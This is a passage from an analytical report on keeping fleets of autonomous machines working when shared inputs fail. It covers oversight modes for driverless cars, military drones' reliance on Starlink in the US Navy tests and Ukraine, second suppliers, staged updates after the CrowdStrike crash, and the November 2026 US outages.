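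### Does human approval help?

Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish oversight modes whose names recur in the literature, and they recommend each mode for a particular job.

| Mode | The person's part | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | None in routine operation | Actions too fast for people, such as balancing a grid |
| Human-on-the-loop | Watches and can interrupt | Steady operation and maintenance |
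| Human-in-the-loop | Approves each high-impact step | Restoring a service, and decisions with grave consequences |
| Human-in-command | Sets goals, limits and rules | Crises and large-scale failures |

The modes fail differently when people are unavailable. Enercon's staff were on the loop, and without them the turbines kept running, fully automated. Waymo's cars were closer to fully automated most of the time, but at some dark traffic lights they switched to human-in-the-loop, and they stopped when the people in the loop became too busy.

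For transport, Sharma and Pursiainen recommend human-in-the-loop or human-in-command in emergencies. Events in San Francisco are evidence against human-in-the-loop for a large fleet. An emergency makes more machines unsure at the same time, so requests for approval increase just as staff run out of capacity to answer them. With 1,000 cars each making a request every 6 minutes, staff would face up to 10,000 decisions an hour. Under human-in-command, staff can mark the area as a blackout or suspend the service with a single decision. Both measures helped or would have helped in San Francisco.

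Sharma and Pursiainen treat the modes as parts of one system that may switch between them, and their criteria for choosing a mode include response time and the load on operators. They also warn that a stream of alerts can overwhelm staff. But their table matches modes to sectors and types of situation and leaves out the number of machines per person, which decided the outcome in San Francisco.

Approval still makes sense where decisions are few and mistakes are severe, such as re-energising a damaged power line. It also makes sense at a junction if it prevents enough crashes. As a rough test, a request is worth sending when

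p × H > t × D,

where p is the chance that the answer prevents a crash, H is the harm of that crash, t is how many minutes the car stands still, and D is the harm done by each minute in that spot. With two-minute answers, t is 2 when an agent is free and almost 23 in the worked queue. So p has to be 11 times as high before the same request is worthwhile, and a car could take the current waiting time into account.

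The objection is that this makes cars more willing to proceed alone when the streets are most chaotic. Waymo says the 7,000 crossings passed without incident, which offers some reassurance. But that record would only show, with 95% confidence, that the incident rate is below about one in 2,300 crossings, and people had confirmed an unknown number of them. People make mistakes too. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave the car wrong information.

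Human-in-command depends on somebody noticing the problem in time. Waymo took almost an hour to suspend service after the requests surged. A blackout marker is also a shared input, so a false one set by a careless employee or an intruder would reach every car in the region. Waymo can limit that risk by having the marker change only how a car behaves at a light the car itself sees is dark.

### Choosing for a fleet

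The port with forty driverless tractors can decide in advance what they should do when they lose support. Suppose its mobile network goes down and every driverless tractor stops where it is. The port still has ten ordinary tractors, which together move 30 containers an hour, but the stopped machines block the lanes. Two recovery crews each need 10 minutes per machine, so clearing all forty takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. In the worst case, the ordinary tractors can't move until the crews finish, and the port fails to move another 100 containers.

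If the tractors instead use their own scanners to drive to marked bays at walking pace, and 36 of them get there, the crews have only four to clear. That takes 20 minutes, and the port handles 10 fewer containers. The port has to keep forty bays free, which uses valuable ground, and keep people on foot out of the lanes while the tractors move without supervision. A tractor whose scanners may be unreliable should still stop on the spot.

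The same rule can cover a slow answer. A tractor that has waited one minute for remote help goes to the nearest bay, even if the connection is working, and its request stays in the queue. With that limit, a staff shortage would fill the bays before it closed the lanes. The engineer then has to repeat the check for each shared input in the port's table, picturing all forty tractors responding at once. Bays don't help, for example, if tractors lose the positioning signal and can't find them.

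## Keeping military drones and vessels working when links are cut

A port may never face an attacker who chooses when to strike and targets an input that many machines share, but armed forces have to expect such an attack when they need their machines most.

A link's average reliability can be a poor guide to its performance in combat, because an opponent may be able to choose when it fails. Suppose a satellite link works 99.9% of the time, so it is down for about 8.8 hours a year, and a navy needs its unmanned boats in action for 100 hours that year. If the outages fall at random, the boats can expect to lose the link for about six minutes of those 100 hours. If an opponent could time the same 8.8 hours of outages to fall during the fighting, the boats would have no link for almost 9% of it.

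Accidents and attacks can cut a link. The company that runs it, or the government behind that company, can also limit the service.

### Two dozen boats off California

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, has close to 10,000 satellites in low orbit. In August 2025 the US Navy was using it to control small unmanned vessels in a test off California when the service went down, and about two dozen boats drifted for almost an hour. Jeans (2026) reported the episode for Reuters in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX*, drawing on internal Navy documents and a person familiar with the matter. Reuters calls the outage global, while heise online's *US drones dependent on Starlink, Ukraine seeks its own path* dates it to 18 August and places it in parts of North America.

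The Navy had already had trouble in April 2025, when it tested boats and flying drones together. Starlink struggled to carry the data needed to control so many machines at once, according to a Navy safety report that also blamed Silvus radios and a Viasat network system. In the weeks before the August outage, the connection dropped repeatedly in another series of tests, for reasons that were not immediately clear. The April problem is arguably more troubling than the outage. Total outages are rare, but a link that overloads will do so whenever the fleet is large enough, and a trial with one or two boats won't reveal the limit.

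The Pentagon did not answer Reuters' questions about the test. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said the department uses multiple resilient systems across its network. That may be true overall, but none of those systems kept these boats under control.

Bryan Clark, who studies autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, thinks the risk is worth taking because Starlink is cheap and available almost everywhere. Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) says that without Starlink the American government would have no worldwide low-orbit network. For many missions, the only choice may be between using a boat that relies on Starlink and having no boat. An opponent would also have to destroy a great many satellites to degrade the service. Clark's argument is strong for short outages at random times, but weaker for a fault that stops the whole network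 or a decision that applies to every terminal, because extra satellites help with neither.

Relying on one supplier also makes it harder for the buyer to negotiate on price. During the American war with Iran in 2026, SpaceX asked the Pentagon for about $25,000 per Starlink terminal, instead of $5,000, for use on LUCAS, a one-way attack drone, according to a Reuters report in Dawn (*Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war*, 2026). Pentagon officials objected that this was a monthly fee meant for aircraft, and that an attack drone uses the link for minutes or hours. FBC News reports that the Pentagon paid the higher price, adding $20,000 to the cost of a drone that had cost about $30,000. The Pentagon has disputed the story (TWZ's *Cost To Link LUCAS Kamikaze Drones To Starlink Highlights Pentagon's Ever-Growing Dependence*) and has said it is looking for competitors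 to Starlink (Engadget's *SpaceX reportedly pressured the Pentagon into paying more for Starlink access*).

### One network along a whole front

The war in Ukraine has tested military dependence on communication links. Ukraine's allies and suppliers have sent it more than 50,000 Starlink terminals in four years, according to the Kyiv Independent's *'Don't believe in fairy tales'*. Mölling explains in *Starlink-Störungen in der Ukraine* that how much a drone needs Starlink depends on its job. A long-range drone aimed at a refinery can follow a route stored before take-off. A medium-range drone sent after a moving truck needs fresh pictures throughout the flight, and an interceptor chasing another drone needs them at high speed. Most short-range drones use ordinary radio or a fibre-optic cable.

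| When | What happened | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2025 | Worldwide Starlink outage | More than two hours |
| 15 September 2025 | Worldwide Starlink outage | About 40 minutes |
| February 2026 | SpaceX cut off unregistered terminals, which Russian units were using | Weeks at least |
| 14 October 2026 | Speed cap on Ukraine's military service | Ten days |
| 10 November 2026 | Speed cap again | Still in force on 2 December |

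Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said that crews flew combat missions without video during the July Starlink outage (Hunder, *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications*, 2025). Forces News reports that he called for more varied means of communication. In September, Starlink failed again along the entire front (Meduza, *Global Starlink outage hits Ukrainian forces across the front*, 2025). Musk has since said that the front would "collapse immediately" without Starlink. It did not collapse during two hours without the service, but two hours is a poor test of a lasting loss.

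Russia lost Starlink service first. Its units had bought terminals through third countries and, from January 2026, fitted them to large numbers of drones, extending their range (Institute for the Study of War (ISW), *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*). After a strike on a passenger train killed six people, Ukraine and SpaceX capped the speed at which terminals would work and then blocked every unregistered one (The Insider, *No connection*, 2026). Russian pilots had to pass on information by radio, and a Ukrainian officer told the Kyiv Independent that he could listen in. ISW was still reporting disruption to Russian drones on 26 February (*ISW Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, February 26, 2026*).

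Ukraine then retook 201 square kilometres in five days, its fastest gain since June 2023. AFP's *Ukraine made fastest battlefield gain in 2.5 years last week* (2026) counts only 72 of those as land that Russia controlled, and the other 129 as land it merely claimed. Headlines credited the shutdown for the gain, and ISW said the attacks were "likely" exploiting the block, according to the Kyiv Post. The damage to Russian communications is well documented, but its role in the territorial gain is an inference.

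Eight months later, a speed cap disrupted Ukraine's own drones. On the night of 13 October, Starshield, the military version of the service, began disconnecting any terminal moving faster than about 160 km/h, and nobody had warned the crews. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026), citing the Ukrainian outlet Oboronka, reports that one soldier's unit blamed the weather at first because ordinary Starlink was working. His unit managed to warn others, but some crews lost drones worth millions of dollars in total and cancelled operations.

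The best measure of the damage is Ukraine's interception rate for Russian jet-powered drones, which fell from 77% to about 74% between 14 and 24 October, according to ISW's figures in NV's *ISW finds Ukraine's jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* (2026). The share that got through therefore rose by about an eighth, from 23% to 26%. In November, President Volodymyr Zelensky blamed the cap for Russian hits on electrical substations. The October figures suggest that the cap explains a small part of those hits, though Russia was launching far more drones by November. Cook (2026), in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, quotes the prime minister as expecting up to 6,500 that month. If 6,500 were launched, a rise of three percentage points would mean 195 more getting through.

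The interception rate held up because Ukraine had other defences, including guns and F-16 fighters, but those cost more. A missile fired from an F-16 costs about $1 million, while most interceptor drones cost $20,000 to $70,000, according to ТСН's *Україна збивала менше реактивних дронів через обмеження Starshield* (2026). The fighters also have other missions and already need more maintenance than they get. The interception rate therefore understates the loss, because it leaves out the extra expense and the added demand on the fighters.

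Medium-range strikes seem to have suffered more, but the evidence comes from interviews. A pilot told the Wall Street Journal that hitting a target now often takes more drones, because more of them lose their connection or get shot down (Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*). Two military sources in Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* described very heavy losses on some missions. However, Andrii Biletskyi, a corps commander, said the October restrictions affected military operations only briefly. TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026) reports that ground units with fixed terminals barely noticed.

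Musk and US officials still dispute who ordered the cap. Musk says the US government controls Starshield (KJZZ's *Musk says SpaceX did restrict Starlink*, 2026), while the officials attribute the cap to him. The Wall Street Journal reported that he authorised the October limits himself (Hindustan Times' *Ukraine's military Starlink is working again, Kyiv says*). In early December Ukraine's foreign minister said limits remained, while US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the system was functioning (Fakti.bg's *Starlink issue in Ukraine*). Ukraine could not reverse the decision itself and needed ten days of diplomacy the first time.

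Jamming has been a more local problem. By July 2026 Russia had fielded ten systems that disrupt Starlink, and Ukraine had destroyed two of them, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia has found way to jam Starlink and take down Ukraine's drones* (2026). Unlike a setting on the supplier's computers, a jammer affects only the area around it, and the other side can find and attack it.

### Why there is no quick replacement

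OneWeb, the network of the European operator Eutelsat, has roughly 600 satellites. Its terminals are bulky and expensive and use a lot of power, and switching from Starlink would mean replacing thousands of terminals because Starlink's can't connect to OneWeb (The Straits Times' *As Ukraine struggles with Starlink and US satellite data*). Many Ukrainian drones would also have to go back to their makers to have their terminals replaced.

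Ukrainian crews described other substitutes to the Wall Street Journal, each with a drawback. Mobile phone networks cover only some areas and are easier to jam. Relays carried by other drones need expensive equipment and delay the video. The Israeli satellite service HiSKY works even over Russia, where Starlink doesn't, but it needs specialists on hand during the mission, so crews save it for valuable targets.

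Government alternatives to Starlink will take years to build. The EU's planned network, IRIS², will not offer its full services before 2029, according to Censor.NET's *Starlink outages in Ukraine have highlighted Europe's critical dependence on US technology*, which cites Bloomberg. Berliner Zeitung's *Wie die Ukraine ihre Verteidigung unabhängiger von den USA machen will* reports that Ukraine's own alternatives will be ready in 2028 at the earliest. A Ukrainian member of parliament told a source cited by heise that one or two of the country's first eight to ten satellites would be for communications, and that covering the country would take several hundred.

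### Letting the drone finish alone

The other way to cope with a broken link is to depend on it less. In a common arrangement, a person marks a target on the video feed, and software on the drone then tracks it and steers towards it. If the link drops, the drone continues to the chosen target. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, called this quite useful because crews often lose the signal just before impact, according to Dnes.bg's summary of a Business Insider interview.

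CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts the share of drones that hit their target at 10 to 20% with manual control and 70 to 80% with autonomous navigation. It describes this as a three- to fourfold improvement, which fits a manual rate of 20%, but at 10% the improvement would be at least sevenfold. Better crews may also have received the new equipment first, which would exaggerate the benefit of autonomous navigation, and CSIS counts landing within a reasonable radius as a hit. Even so, the gap is too wide for these factors to explain all of it.

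Ukraine's defence ministry and its technology agency, Brave1, ran a more controlled trial in 2026. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving vehicle from more than 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each firm had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven firms passed, according to RBC-Ukraine.

With only three attempts, a module that hits half the time would pass half the time. If all seven modules were that poor, the chance of six or more passing would be about 6%, so the group as a whole probably hits more than half the time. But the trial can't rank the firms, and because it used one scenario, it doesn't show whether the seven modules would fail on the same unfamiliar scene.

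Ukraine's use of AI-guided drones is growing fast. About 0.5% of the drones it bought in 2024 had AI guidance, according to an estimate in Breaking Defense (2025). Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* reports that AI-guided strikes rose tenfold during 2026, though the defense ministry's announcement gives no starting number.

Onboard guidance moves the shared weakness from the communications link to the recognition model. A drone that recognises its target can do without a link for part of a flight, but CSIS reports that recognition models need constant new data from the battlefield because the other side keeps changing its decoys and camouflage. The fleet therefore depends on whoever gathers the pictures, trains the model and sends out the update. In a table of shared inputs like the port's, the drone's tolerance for losing communications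 might rise from none to half an hour, but its entry for the AI model would matter far more than before.

Drones from different makers may also share weaknesses. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the firm Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone models on 500,000 hours of footage from Ukraine. A collection this large should improve the models, but if several makers train on it, their models may all perform poorly on whatever it lacks, such as another climate or another army's vehicles. Crews can tell within seconds that a link is lost, but they may need many failed missions to notice that the software has stopped recognising something.

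One way to measure how much people still decide is the age of the last human decision when the drone strikes. CSIS gives an average recognition range of one kilometre in combat, which a drone flying at 160 km/h covers in about 22 seconds. Little changes on a road in that time, though a car can still drive into the drone's path. A drone that flies 200 kilometres at that speed and then looks for the target itself acts on orders at least 75 minutes old. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* uses that distance to argue that complete autonomy has serious limits, since an error on the way could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

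If CSIS's figures are roughly right, automated guidance over the last kilometre may be safer for bystanders than a person on a failing link. At CSIS's hit rates for manual control, ten hits take 50 to 100 drones, and 40 to 90 of them come down somewhere else. At its higher rates for guided drones, ten hits take about 13 or 14 drones, and three or four miss. This argument doesn't apply to software that chooses the target, because a drone can accurately hit a target that was wrongly chosen.

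Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Nover that Ukraine was not yet using "killer robots" (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). Zelensky has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*). Cutting links pushes in that direction because it makes drones that can operate without a human more attractive.

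### Parts from abroad

Imported components are a second shared input, but a cut in their supply takes effect more slowly. When a drone maker's supplier stops deliveries, drones already in the field keep flying, and production falls weeks later.

There is little evidence on this. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian AI Drones Revolutionize Combat* reports that China stopped sending drone components to Ukraine and that makers quickly found other suppliers in Europe, the United States and elsewhere. It gives no source and doesn't mention the cost of the new parts. It also reports that at least 70% of Ukrainian drones are built entirely in Ukraine, but this may describe where the drones are assembled rather than where their motors and chips come from.

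Stockpiled parts can cover a supply cut for a time, but armies use up drones like ammunition, so the stock has to be huge. StrategyPage gives Ukraine's total for 2024 as 1.5 million drones, or 125,000 a month. A two-month reserve would be 250,000 sets of parts, including a million motors if each drone has four. The motors would also become obsolete quickly because designs change every few months. A second supplier who already delivers a small share and can increase it may be a better reserve.

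The satellite terminal is also a foreign component, and the hardest to replace, because it ties the drone to one company's network. An army can swap a motor for a similar one, but a Starlink terminal works only with SpaceX's consent, which has geographical limits. By August 2026, Ukraine had made little progress in persuading Musk to allow Starlink on drones inside Russia, according to the Financial Times' *Ukraine seeks Musk's go-ahead to use Starlink-equipped drones inside Russia* (2026).

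### What a planner can choose

| Choice | What it helps with | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent links | Losing any one network | Extra terminals, weight and specialists |
| A mixed fleet | A fault in one link or one program | Two sets of parts, software and training |
| Agreed behaviour on loss of contact | The first minutes or hours | Machines act on old orders |
| Training without satellites | Crews who know only one way to work | Time, and less realistic large exercises |

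Suppose a navy has 24 unmanned boats watching a strait, and each sends video at 4 megabits per second, for a total of 96. The backup satellite service carries only 10, enough for video from two boats. But position reports and short orders take perhaps 0.02 megabits per second per boat, or about half a megabit for all 24. The navy can therefore stay in touch with the whole fleet and receive video from two boats, provided the boats can steer and avoid collisions by themselves. A backup link is therefore much more useful to a boat with some autonomy than to one that a person steers throughout.

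The boats also need instructions for when both links fail. Civilian vehicles can usually stop or move aside, but a boat that stops in a contested strait may be lost. If every boat goes home instead, an opponent can empty the strait by cutting the links. The navy could tell the boats to keep patrolling for three hours, start no attack without contact, and then return. Three hours would probably have outlasted all three Starlink outages of 2025, but not ten days of restrictions, for which the navy needs the second link. Continuing alone also risks a collision, since nobody can warn a boat that a fishing fleet has moved into its path.

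Using software from two makers keeps only part of a fleet working after a bad update. If 24 boats are split evenly between the two, one bad update leaves 12 working, as long as the programs are different. That is enough for a strait that needs ten boats but not for one that needs twenty.

Training without satellites is probably the cheapest item in the table. The Navy learned how its boats depended on Starlink from an unplanned outage, but it could have learned the same thing by switching the link off during a planned exercise. Exercises should also include partial failures, such as a link that drops only at high speed, because Ukrainian crews at first mistook that kind of failure for bad weather.

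## Diversifying suppliers and staging software updates

Whether a second supplier for a navy's boats or a port's vehicles is worth the cost depends on how much worse it would be to lose every machine than to lose half.

Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance per year of a fault that stops every machine it has sold. An operator with one supplier then has a 2% chance per year that its whole fleet stops. If it buys half its machines from each of two suppliers, and their faults are independent, the chance that at least one supplier has a fault is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. The chance that both do in the same year is 0.02², or 0.04%, and even then the stoppages would probably fall weeks apart. The average loss doesn't change, because the operator loses half as much about twice as often.

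The 0.04% figure holds only if the suppliers have nothing important in common. Suppose instead that both use a component that has a 1% chance of failing and accounts for half of each supplier's 2% failure risk.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing everything | Chance of losing exactly half | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 2% | None | 2% of the fleet |
| Two independent suppliers | 0.04% | 3.9% | 2% of the fleet |
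| Two suppliers with a shared component | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2% of the fleet |

The chance of total loss is back to about 1%. Two suppliers' products can also share a weakness without sharing a part, because separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

Because the average amount lost is the same with one supplier or two, a second supplier helps only if losing everything is more than twice as bad as losing half. If T is the harm from losing everything and H the harm from losing half, the average annual harm is 0.02T with one supplier and 0.0392H + 0.0004T with two independent ones. The second supplier therefore reduces average annual harm by 0.0196 × (T − 2H), which must outweigh the expense of running two systems.

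The hypothetical port that moves 10,000 containers a day passes this test easily. When all its driverless vehicles stopped for five days, it fell 27,000 moves behind, 12,000 more than its customers' stock could cover. If only half the vehicles stop, the port loses 3,500 moves on the first day and 1,500 on each of the next four days, after the extra drivers arrive. The total is 9,500, so no customer runs out of stock.

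Suppose a late container costs $100 and one that leaves a customer with empty shelves costs $5,000. The full stoppage then costs $61.5 million and the half stoppage just under $1 million. A second, independent supplier saves the port about $1.2 million in an average year, but one that shares the component saves only $0.6 million. If the second system costs $800,000 a year to run, the port should buy it only if the supplier is independent, so it needs to find out what the two suppliers share before it signs.

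If a service collapses whenever fewer than 60% of its machines work, splitting them equally between two suppliers instead of using one raises the chance of collapse from 2% to about 4%, because losing either half is enough to cause it. Three equal suppliers would lower the chance to about 0.12%, because two would have to fail, but the operator would have three systems to maintain.

### What a second supplier costs

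Spare parts are the easiest cost to work out. If the port uses four steering motors a month and wants at least a 95% chance of not running out before the next delivery, it needs eight in stock. If it splits the fleet between two makes, each using two motors a month, it needs five of each, or ten in all. Technicians and remote staff also have to learn two systems, and they get half as much practice on each.

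Security risks are harder to quantify. Every supplier with remote access gives intruders another route in, and an intruder satisfied with stopping half the fleet can attack the weaker supplier. A small firm may have few security staff, so assuming that both suppliers have a 2% risk can understate the small firm's risk. If the second supplier's risk is 5%, the average loss rises from 2% of the fleet to 3.5%, and a total loss has to be about 3.6 times as bad as losing half before the second supplier is worthwhile. It would still be worthwhile for the port, but probably not for a warehouse that can catch up by working late.

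Equipment of two makes on one network also has to work together. A contractor said flights across the United States were grounded in November 2026 because two types of router did not work together.

### Sending an update to a few machines first

Staged updates limit the damage from a bad release, even without a second supplier. The supplier sends new software to a small group of machines, waits to see whether anything breaks, and then moves on to larger groups, often called rings. With automatic rollback, each machine keeps its previous version, and a small separate program restores it if the new one fails to start. The operator can also keep part of the fleet on the old version for weeks after everyone else has updated.

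The security company CrowdStrike used none of these stages for a file it sent out on 19 July 2024. About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed and kept restarting. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that these were under 1% of all Windows machines, but hospitals, airlines and other organisations suffered major disruption.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the company's program, which regularly receives files of new attack patterns to look for. One type of pattern had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for months because every test and every early file had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field. One of the patterns sent on 19 July had a real condition there, so the program looked for a 21st value, read memory beyond the end of its list and crashed. Windows crashed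 too because the program runs inside its core.

A separate checking tool had approved the file because it was also built on the assumption that there would be 21 values. New versions of the program go through long tests, including Microsoft's certification, but pattern files skipped these tests because CrowdStrike treated them as configuration data. The company has since begun releasing the files to a small trial group first and then to progressively larger groups, with a wait at each stage and a rollback if problems appear. Customers can also choose when and where they receive the files.

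Fleet operators should check whether changes to data and settings skip the staged rollout used for new code. A new map or a changed voltage limit can stop a machine just as new code can, so it should go through the same stages.

Staging would very probably have caught this fault, because each computer crashed when it next received a certain routine message from Windows. If 0.1% of the affected computers had received the file first, 8,500 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Rollback would have helped only if it ran on the computer itself, since a machine that crashes at every start may not stay running long enough to download a correction. By 29 July, ten days after the crashes, about 99% as many Windows machines as usual were in contact with CrowdStrike.

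Less obvious faults take longer to find. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that stops one updated robot in 100 each day, an operator needs about 300 robot-days of testing, such as 100 robots for three days or ten robots for a month. Any trial held in summer can miss a fault that appears only in conditions such as heavy snow.

### Fixing flaws in three days

Waiting is also dangerous when the update closes a security hole. AI has made such holes much quicker to find. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Google warned in November that some attackers now use AI systems to scan new updates, work out which flaw each one fixes and build an attack on it (Los Angeles Times, *‘It’s not fine’*). When an update is staged, a fix sent to the first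 tenth of a fleet can therefore show an attacker what is wrong with the rest.

In June 2026 CISA gave American civilian agencies three days to deal with the most serious flaws. Earlier deadlines had averaged two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). Four questions decide the urgency:

- Can an attacker reach the machine from the internet?
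- Has anyone already exploited the flaw?
- Can software carry out the attack automatically?
- How much control would the attacker gain?

Federal News Network reports that three of the four are enough to trigger the three-day limit, while the example in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* includes all four.

The order also specifies which flaws agencies can fix later. At one large agency that CISA examined, 1% of flaws needed action within three days and more than 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Industry-wide figures are similar. Of about 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, attackers are known to have used 1,363, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck told Reuters (*Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, The Business Times, 2026).

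Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day limit, and the record supports him. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on that list, down from 38% the year before, and took a median of 43 days to do so. But the order doesn't always require a patch. Agencies may instead disable the vulnerable equipment or disconnect it from the internet, according to Satter (2026), in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*.

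### Six outages in a week

In mid-November 2026 a run of failures in the United States led many people to suspect that rushed patching had begun to break things.

| Date | What failed | Official explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365, including Outlook email | A hidden defect in a change from July |
| 13 November | The air traffic control network, which halted flights nationwide | A router installation that flooded the network with messages |
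| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase's banking services | An internal software bug |
| 17 November | Apple's iCloud and Apple Pay | An internal update |
| 17 November | The National Security Agency's (NSA) classified internal network | Trouble during routine maintenance |

The hotel company Marriott also had a major outage on 17 November. Bank executives and the NSA privately told members of Congress that hurried fixes for AI-found flaws had overwhelmed systems, according to three people who spoke to *The Washington Sun*. Stanciuc repeats the report but had not confirmed it. *Warner on recent tech outages* (Thompson, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner made a similar argument in public, though he saw no evidence of an attack by AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also pointed to heavy patching and upgrading of old systems, but told a House committee that nothing so far indicated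 a link between the outages.

Rushed patching doesn't explain the two best-documented failures well. Microsoft's began with a change that had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble, according to the company's account in Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage*. The change affected the gateway servers that pass users' traffic to Microsoft 365. It could make a server freeze under heavy load, and the load tests had missed this because they focused on weaker machines, where the defect was less severe.

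About 15 hours before the outage, Microsoft's Teams service moved its traffic onto the gateway that handles email. Almost 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service when the American working day reached its peak. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes these conditions as normal, even in combination. When the first servers froze, the system automatically sent their users to other servers, which then froze too, until more than 80% had stopped responding. If demand had stayed the same, each remaining server would have faced five times its usual load.

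The staged update had already reached every server, so staging could not contain the fault. Teams and several other services recovered earlier by moving to another gateway, but email had no alternative. Microsoft's usual rollback didn't work quickly because the change was several months old. Servers that came back froze again under the waiting traffic, so engineers had to take them out of service in groups, and each needed five steps, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Operators may therefore also need to bring machines back in stages after a fault.

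### The router in Arkansas

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs American air traffic control over a network that the contractor L3Harris maintains. On 13 November an L3Harris technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, was replacing a copper line with optical fibre and installing a new Juniper router. The network began to receive 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Radar and radio links became unreliable at 17 of the FAA's 22 regional centres, and the FAA stopped departures nationwide.

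MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the trouble started at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stop. Aircraft already in the air landed safely.

FAA chief Bryan Bedford gave Congress a preliminary explanation on 1 December. The technician had tried and failed to install the device on 21 October. When he came back, a fault in the main fibre line stopped the router from configuring itself, and he "ultimately forced it through", Bedford said. This flooded the backup copper line with messages, which spread across the network (FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*).

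Others put the blame elsewhere. L3Harris described an incompatibility between two types of router, which the move to fibre had made worse. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns Juniper, believes its device worked as the installer had configured it. According to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators on 2 December that the contractor was at fault and the router was sound. He also admitted that the FAA should have supervised the contractor better, and asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

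These accounts partly overlap, since a badly configured router could have started the flood and older equipment that handled the messages poorly could have spread it. L3Harris says it has asked the router's manufacturer to change its software, but Hewlett Packard Enterprise told reporters it had received no such request. The request may have gone to Cisco, which made the older routers and has not commented (Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026)). Every party has money or blame at stake, so the cause remains unsettled until the inspector general reports.

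If L3Harris is right, the case shows a drawback of mixed equipment. The mixture also let the FAA keep the network running on Cisco routers that had been in place for 25 years while technicians tested the new ones, as AP's *FAA halts installation of Juniper routers after air traffic disruption* (2026) reports.

The FAA was staging the change carefully by the usual measures. It had tested the router for a year before installation began, according to Engadget's *FAA suspends installation of router that led to a ground stop*. Only 69 of more than 3,600 planned routers were in operation, and officials counted 68 earlier installations without trouble. But 68 successes do not rule out a failure rate that would matter across the full programme. If one installation in 25 caused a failure, there would still be a 6% chance of 68 successes in a row, and the full programme would cause about 144 failures.

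Small stages also limit damage only when a faulty machine can't harm anything else. A delivery robot that crashes in a trial blocks one pavement, but a router can spread its fault to every centre on the network. The FAA needed barriers between sites as well as a slow rollout, and it has since disabled the broadcasting function on about 60 of the new routers. According to Bedford, the first attempt at El Dorado had failed three weeks earlier, which was a warning. A rule to return the old equipment to service after two failed attempts would have ended the job there. Doing the work at night would also have been safer. The FAA usually did such work at remote sites during the day and is now reconsidering that.

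### Was there a common factor?

T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, told the Los Angeles Times that pure coincidence was "statistically improbable" and suggested a shared vendor, update or dependency. Herbert Lin of Stanford thought a common agent very unlikely but could not rule one out. The likelihood of coincidence depends on how often large outages normally happen, and Marlin gave no rate. If they occur independently about once a week, about 3% of years would include a week with six or more, but if they occur twice a week, more than half of all years would.

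Rob Karas, a senior official at CISA, had his team compare that week's network outages with those of the previous 52 weeks. He said on 18 November that they were "up a little bit", but not significantly (MeriTalk (2026)). This is the best evidence against a hidden common cause, though it only counts outages, so a nationwide ground stop has the same weight as a small firm's website going down. It fits the official explanations, which describe separate faults in systems that happened to be important.

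Pressure to patch may still have contributed to the banks' outages. A source at one major bank told Reuters about a rush to deal with a wave of patches. No published evidence connects a particular security fix to any of the outages in the table.

### Choosing how long to wait

An operator can compare the danger of a faulty update with the danger of delaying a fix. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 robots is due a security fix, and there is a 1% chance that the fix contains a fault that would stop the fleet. If it does, each updated robot has a 1% chance a day of revealing the fault during a trial. The operator updates 100 robots and makes the other 900 wait. While they wait, an attacker may use the unfixed flaw to stop them. The table gives the chance of losing most of the fleet from either cause.

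| Length of trial | Attack risk 0.01% a day | Attack risk 0.1% a day | Attack risk 1% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
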